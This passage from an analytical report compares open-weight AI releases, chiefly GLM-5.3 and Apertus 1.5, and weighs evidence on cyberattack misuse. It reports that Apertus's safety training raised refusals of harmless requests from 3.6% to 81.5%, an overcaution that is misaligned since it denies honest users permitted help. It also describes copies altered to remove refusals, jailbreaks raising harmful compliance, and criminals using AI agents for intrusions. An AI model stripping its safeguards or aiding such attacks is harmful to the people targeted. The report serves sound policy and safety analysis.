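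Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese company had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, eWeek reported. The delay was still a much weaker precaution than those of the leading American companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

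Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Reports disagree about the severity of the flaws, with SC Media counting 1,097 as medium to high and Axios describing more than 1,000 as high or critical. The discoveries help users only if maintainers confirm and fix the flaws.

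Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for finding flaws in websites and that its low cost would help defenders. The low cost also helps attackers, and copies altered to remove the model's refusals appeared within days of the public release.

Two weeks was probably long enough to find obvious faults in the model's safeguards, but far too short for software makers to fix thousands of flaws and for users to install the fixes. The delay could not make the refusals permanent, as Anthropic's later tests confirmed. Giving vetted defenders a longer period with the model would have been more useful than further refusal training, though a rival could have ended that advantage by publishing a similar model.

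### What followed GLM-5.3

Anthropic predicted serious consequences from GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues concluded in late September that the model's weak safeguards had given malicious people significantly more hacking ability, but acknowledged that defenders could use it too. The report revived a wider argument between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Anthropic sells hosted access.

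Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, who said the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. This is compatible with her 2023 argument for keeping some highly capable models closed, in which she also counted wider control over AI as a benefit.

On 6 October, Lambert argued that the warnings had not come true. In his view, GLM-5.3 had roughly the abilities that had alarmed people when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, yet its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He inferred that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in risk. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, likewise reported that nobody had publicly attributed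 a serious attack to the model by 6 October.

How much this silence proves depends on how often people would notice such an attack and identify the model behind it. By Bayes' rule:

Odds of serious use after the silence = odds before × chance of silence if serious use occurred ÷ chance of silence if it did not

Someone might start out believing there was a 50% chance that attackers were making serious use of GLM-5.3. If serious use had a 20% chance of becoming public within the first month, a month without public reports should lower that estimate only to 44%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to 17%. The 20% figure seems more realistic, because victims may take months to discover an intrusion and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert's observation was therefore better evidence against an immediate, obvious disaster than against a steady increase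 in attacks.

His conclusion about an April leak has another weakness. Vetted defenders had nearly five months to use Mythos to find and fix flaws before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had done most of that work. That head start may be part of the reason September was quiet, so the quiet can't show that it was unnecessary.

### The October flaws

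In late October, several severe flaws became public within days, and people began to call the month "Black October". The most widely reported pair, PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run their own code on servers that use PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. A flaw in GitLab, a system for storing and managing software, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in and affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

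Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found the PHP flaws and built working attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Neither model has open weights. A human audit had identified one of the flaws in 2024, but the maintainers had other priorities, and nobody could work out how to exploit it until the companies used AI.

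Attackers also exploited the flaws before the fix came out on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for letting out a video of the attack and another company for publishing fixes six hours early. These accounts do not show which models, if any, the attackers used. GLM-5.3 is plausible because Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published Firefox fixes into attacks within two days, but a hosted model or a skilled person could also have done the work. Silcock notes that some critics considered the PHP attacks overblown because they assumed unrealistic server setups.

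In other cases, attackers did use AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a series of actions. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used agents to break into systems and steal data, with a person approving the steps. The campaign targeted an estimated 62 organisations. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

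Neither case settles the argument about weights. Open-source agent software can send its requests to a closed model, and many open-weight models are available through hosted services as well as by download. To count such an attack against open release, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used, how they ran it, and whether they could have done the same without its published weights.

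By 25 October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand were asking in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether they had been wrong about these risks. In his article five days later, Lambert largely stood by his earlier argument but doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry builds and maintains software, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished extra work for technology companies from the failure of public infrastructure.

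This was a sensible correction, because the original claim was hard to test. Lambert had described his opponents as making a falsifiable prediction, but the statements he collected ranged from the podcaster Rob Wiblin's that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster" to Anthropic's that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". A fair test would have needed a date, a measure of harm and a way to link the harm to open weights, and the October flaws provide none of these. They are good evidence that AI is changing computer security, but little evidence of how much GLM-5.3's publication contributed.

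The dispute may matter less for policy than either side suggests. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in 2026 that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It called keeping such models from malicious people "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to improve their own and companies' security. That advice is sound whatever happened in October, but delaying access to such models still has some value because defenders need time to improve security.

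### Apertus 1.5: nearly everything public

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led development of Apertus 1.5. They released it in October 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Xu and colleagues describe five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values. Recipes are the exact training procedures, and values are the principles in a public charter for how the models should behave. The team also published the base models and post-training checkpoints.

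According to the developers, each component makes something different possible:

- With the weights, a public agency can run the model without depending on a supplier, and can count on its behaviour staying the same.
- The data lets outsiders inspect what the model learned from.
- Institutions that can't afford to train a large model from scratch can use the recipes to develop this one further.
- Someone who disagrees with a principle in the charter can see what to change and retrain the model.

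The developers also openly state the main risk: people can fine-tune the weights to remove the models' safety behaviour and misuse the models on a large scale. Before release, they therefore made versions of every candidate with the refusals removed, to test what a determined attacker would use, and gave outside evaluators access. Testers checked whether these versions would help with weapons, child sexual abuse and other serious harms. A single likely and severe danger could stop the release.

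Although their project is committed to full openness, Xu and colleagues withheld one document, the report with the detailed criteria for these tests, because the criteria could help malicious people. Anyone can ask for the report. Ordinary users lose little, but outsiders cannot check from the public material alone how demanding the tests were.

The developers describe limited ability, rather than safety training, as their main defence against malicious use, and the published scores show why they did not rely on refusals. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of openly harmful requests on one standard test, but with 31.5% when the testers added human-written jailbreaks. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the larger model scored 56.7%, almost the same as Meta's older Llama 3.3 at 57.1%. That suggests a low marginal risk, although a test of written knowledge is a poor measure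 of practical help.

Safety training also made the smaller model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of requests that resemble harmful ones but are meant to be harmless, its refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of post-training to 81.5% in the finished version. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the exact rate of mistaken refusals is uncertain, but the increase is large. Attackers can remove these refusals, but honest users have to put up with them or retrain the model.

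Full release has already helped researchers investigate a fault. The models sometimes produce text claiming that another company made them, a problem the first version didn't have. The developers searched their post-training data and found nothing that taught this, so they suspect subtler traces in text generated by other AI models. Outsiders can check this explanation against the same data and checkpoints. With only the weights, they could confirm the behaviour but couldn't check whether the post-training data taught it directly.

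The team can also use the download page where people accept the use policy to send updates to organisations that deploy the models. This partly makes up for being unable to recall the models. They had been out for only weeks by early December, so it is too soon to say much about misuse.

### The five side by side

| Model | How the weights became public | What else came out | Safeguards | Known aftermath |
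|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four steps, February to November 2019, on OpenAI's schedule | Paper | None | Little known misuse; useful privacy research |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022, by Stability AI, after a leak | Code, links to training images, use-restricted licence | Removable filter outside the weights | Extensive sexual abuse imagery; audits of the training data |
| LLaMA | March 2023, by a leak about a week after Meta's research release | Paper, inference code | None | Cheap adaptations; research on jailbreaks; little misuse traced to the leak |
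| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026, by Z.ai, about two weeks after partners got access | Test scores | Refusals in the weights | Altered copies within days; use by defenders; role in later attacks unclear |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026, by the Swiss team, after outside tests | Code, data, recipes, checkpoints, charter | Refusals in the weights | Early research use; too recent to judge misuse |

Known harm does not increase with the number of components released. Stable Diffusion has a much longer record of harm than Apertus 1.5, which came with far more material. Stable Diffusion let people with little skill easily make a kind of illegal image that had been difficult to produce, and the results were often visible online. Publishing the training recipe for a model of modest ability seems to matter much less for safety than publishing the weights of one that is unusually good at something harmful.

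Developers also had less control over timing than their plans implied. Leaks disrupted the releases of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, and independent copies of GPT-2 appeared before its staged release was finished. Z.ai kept to its timetable, perhaps because two weeks left little time for problems and its partners worked in controlled settings. A plan for staged release should therefore specify what the developer will do if the weights leak.

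### Why the cases don't settle the question

A case history records only what followed the actual release, so it can't measure marginal risk by itself. If OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 in February 2019, the outcome might have been no worse. If Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion private, another group might have published a similar model a few months later. Guesses about these alternatives can be reasonable, but the historical record can't confirm them.

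The record of harm is also incomplete, and more so for some kinds of harm than others:

Reported cases = actual cases × chance of discovery × chance that someone identifies the model

If victims discovered 30 of 100 attacks and investigators identified the model in 5% of those 30, only one or two cases would become public. Nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer, and a phishing email or piece of malicious code may carry no sign of which model wrote it. Abuse images are easier to count once people share them, and offenders sometimes discuss their tools. Part of the contrast between Stable Diffusion and the language models may therefore reflect what investigators can see. Evidence of benefits is also uneven, because researchers publish their successes while a company that prevents an attack may tell nobody.

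The oldest releases are poor guides to the newest because the models differ in ability. GPT-2 could write a few convincing paragraphs, whereas GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on current browsers. The absence of a disaster in 2019 doesn't mean that every later model will also avoid one. GLM-5.3's abilities also don't show that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, since each decision depended on what that model could do and what defences existed at the time.

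Better records could narrow the uncertainty about hacking. Researchers could list the known flaws that GLM-5.3 managed to exploit in tests and those it did not, then compare attacks on both groups before and after its release:

Estimated effect = change in attacks on flaws the model can exploit − change in attacks on the other flaws

For example, if monthly attacks rose from 20 to 50 in the first group and from 20 to 35 in the second, the estimate would be 15 extra attacks a month. This comparison would remove trends that affect both groups equally. It would not separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of closed models that can exploit the same flaws, so investigators would also need usage records from the companies that host those closed models.
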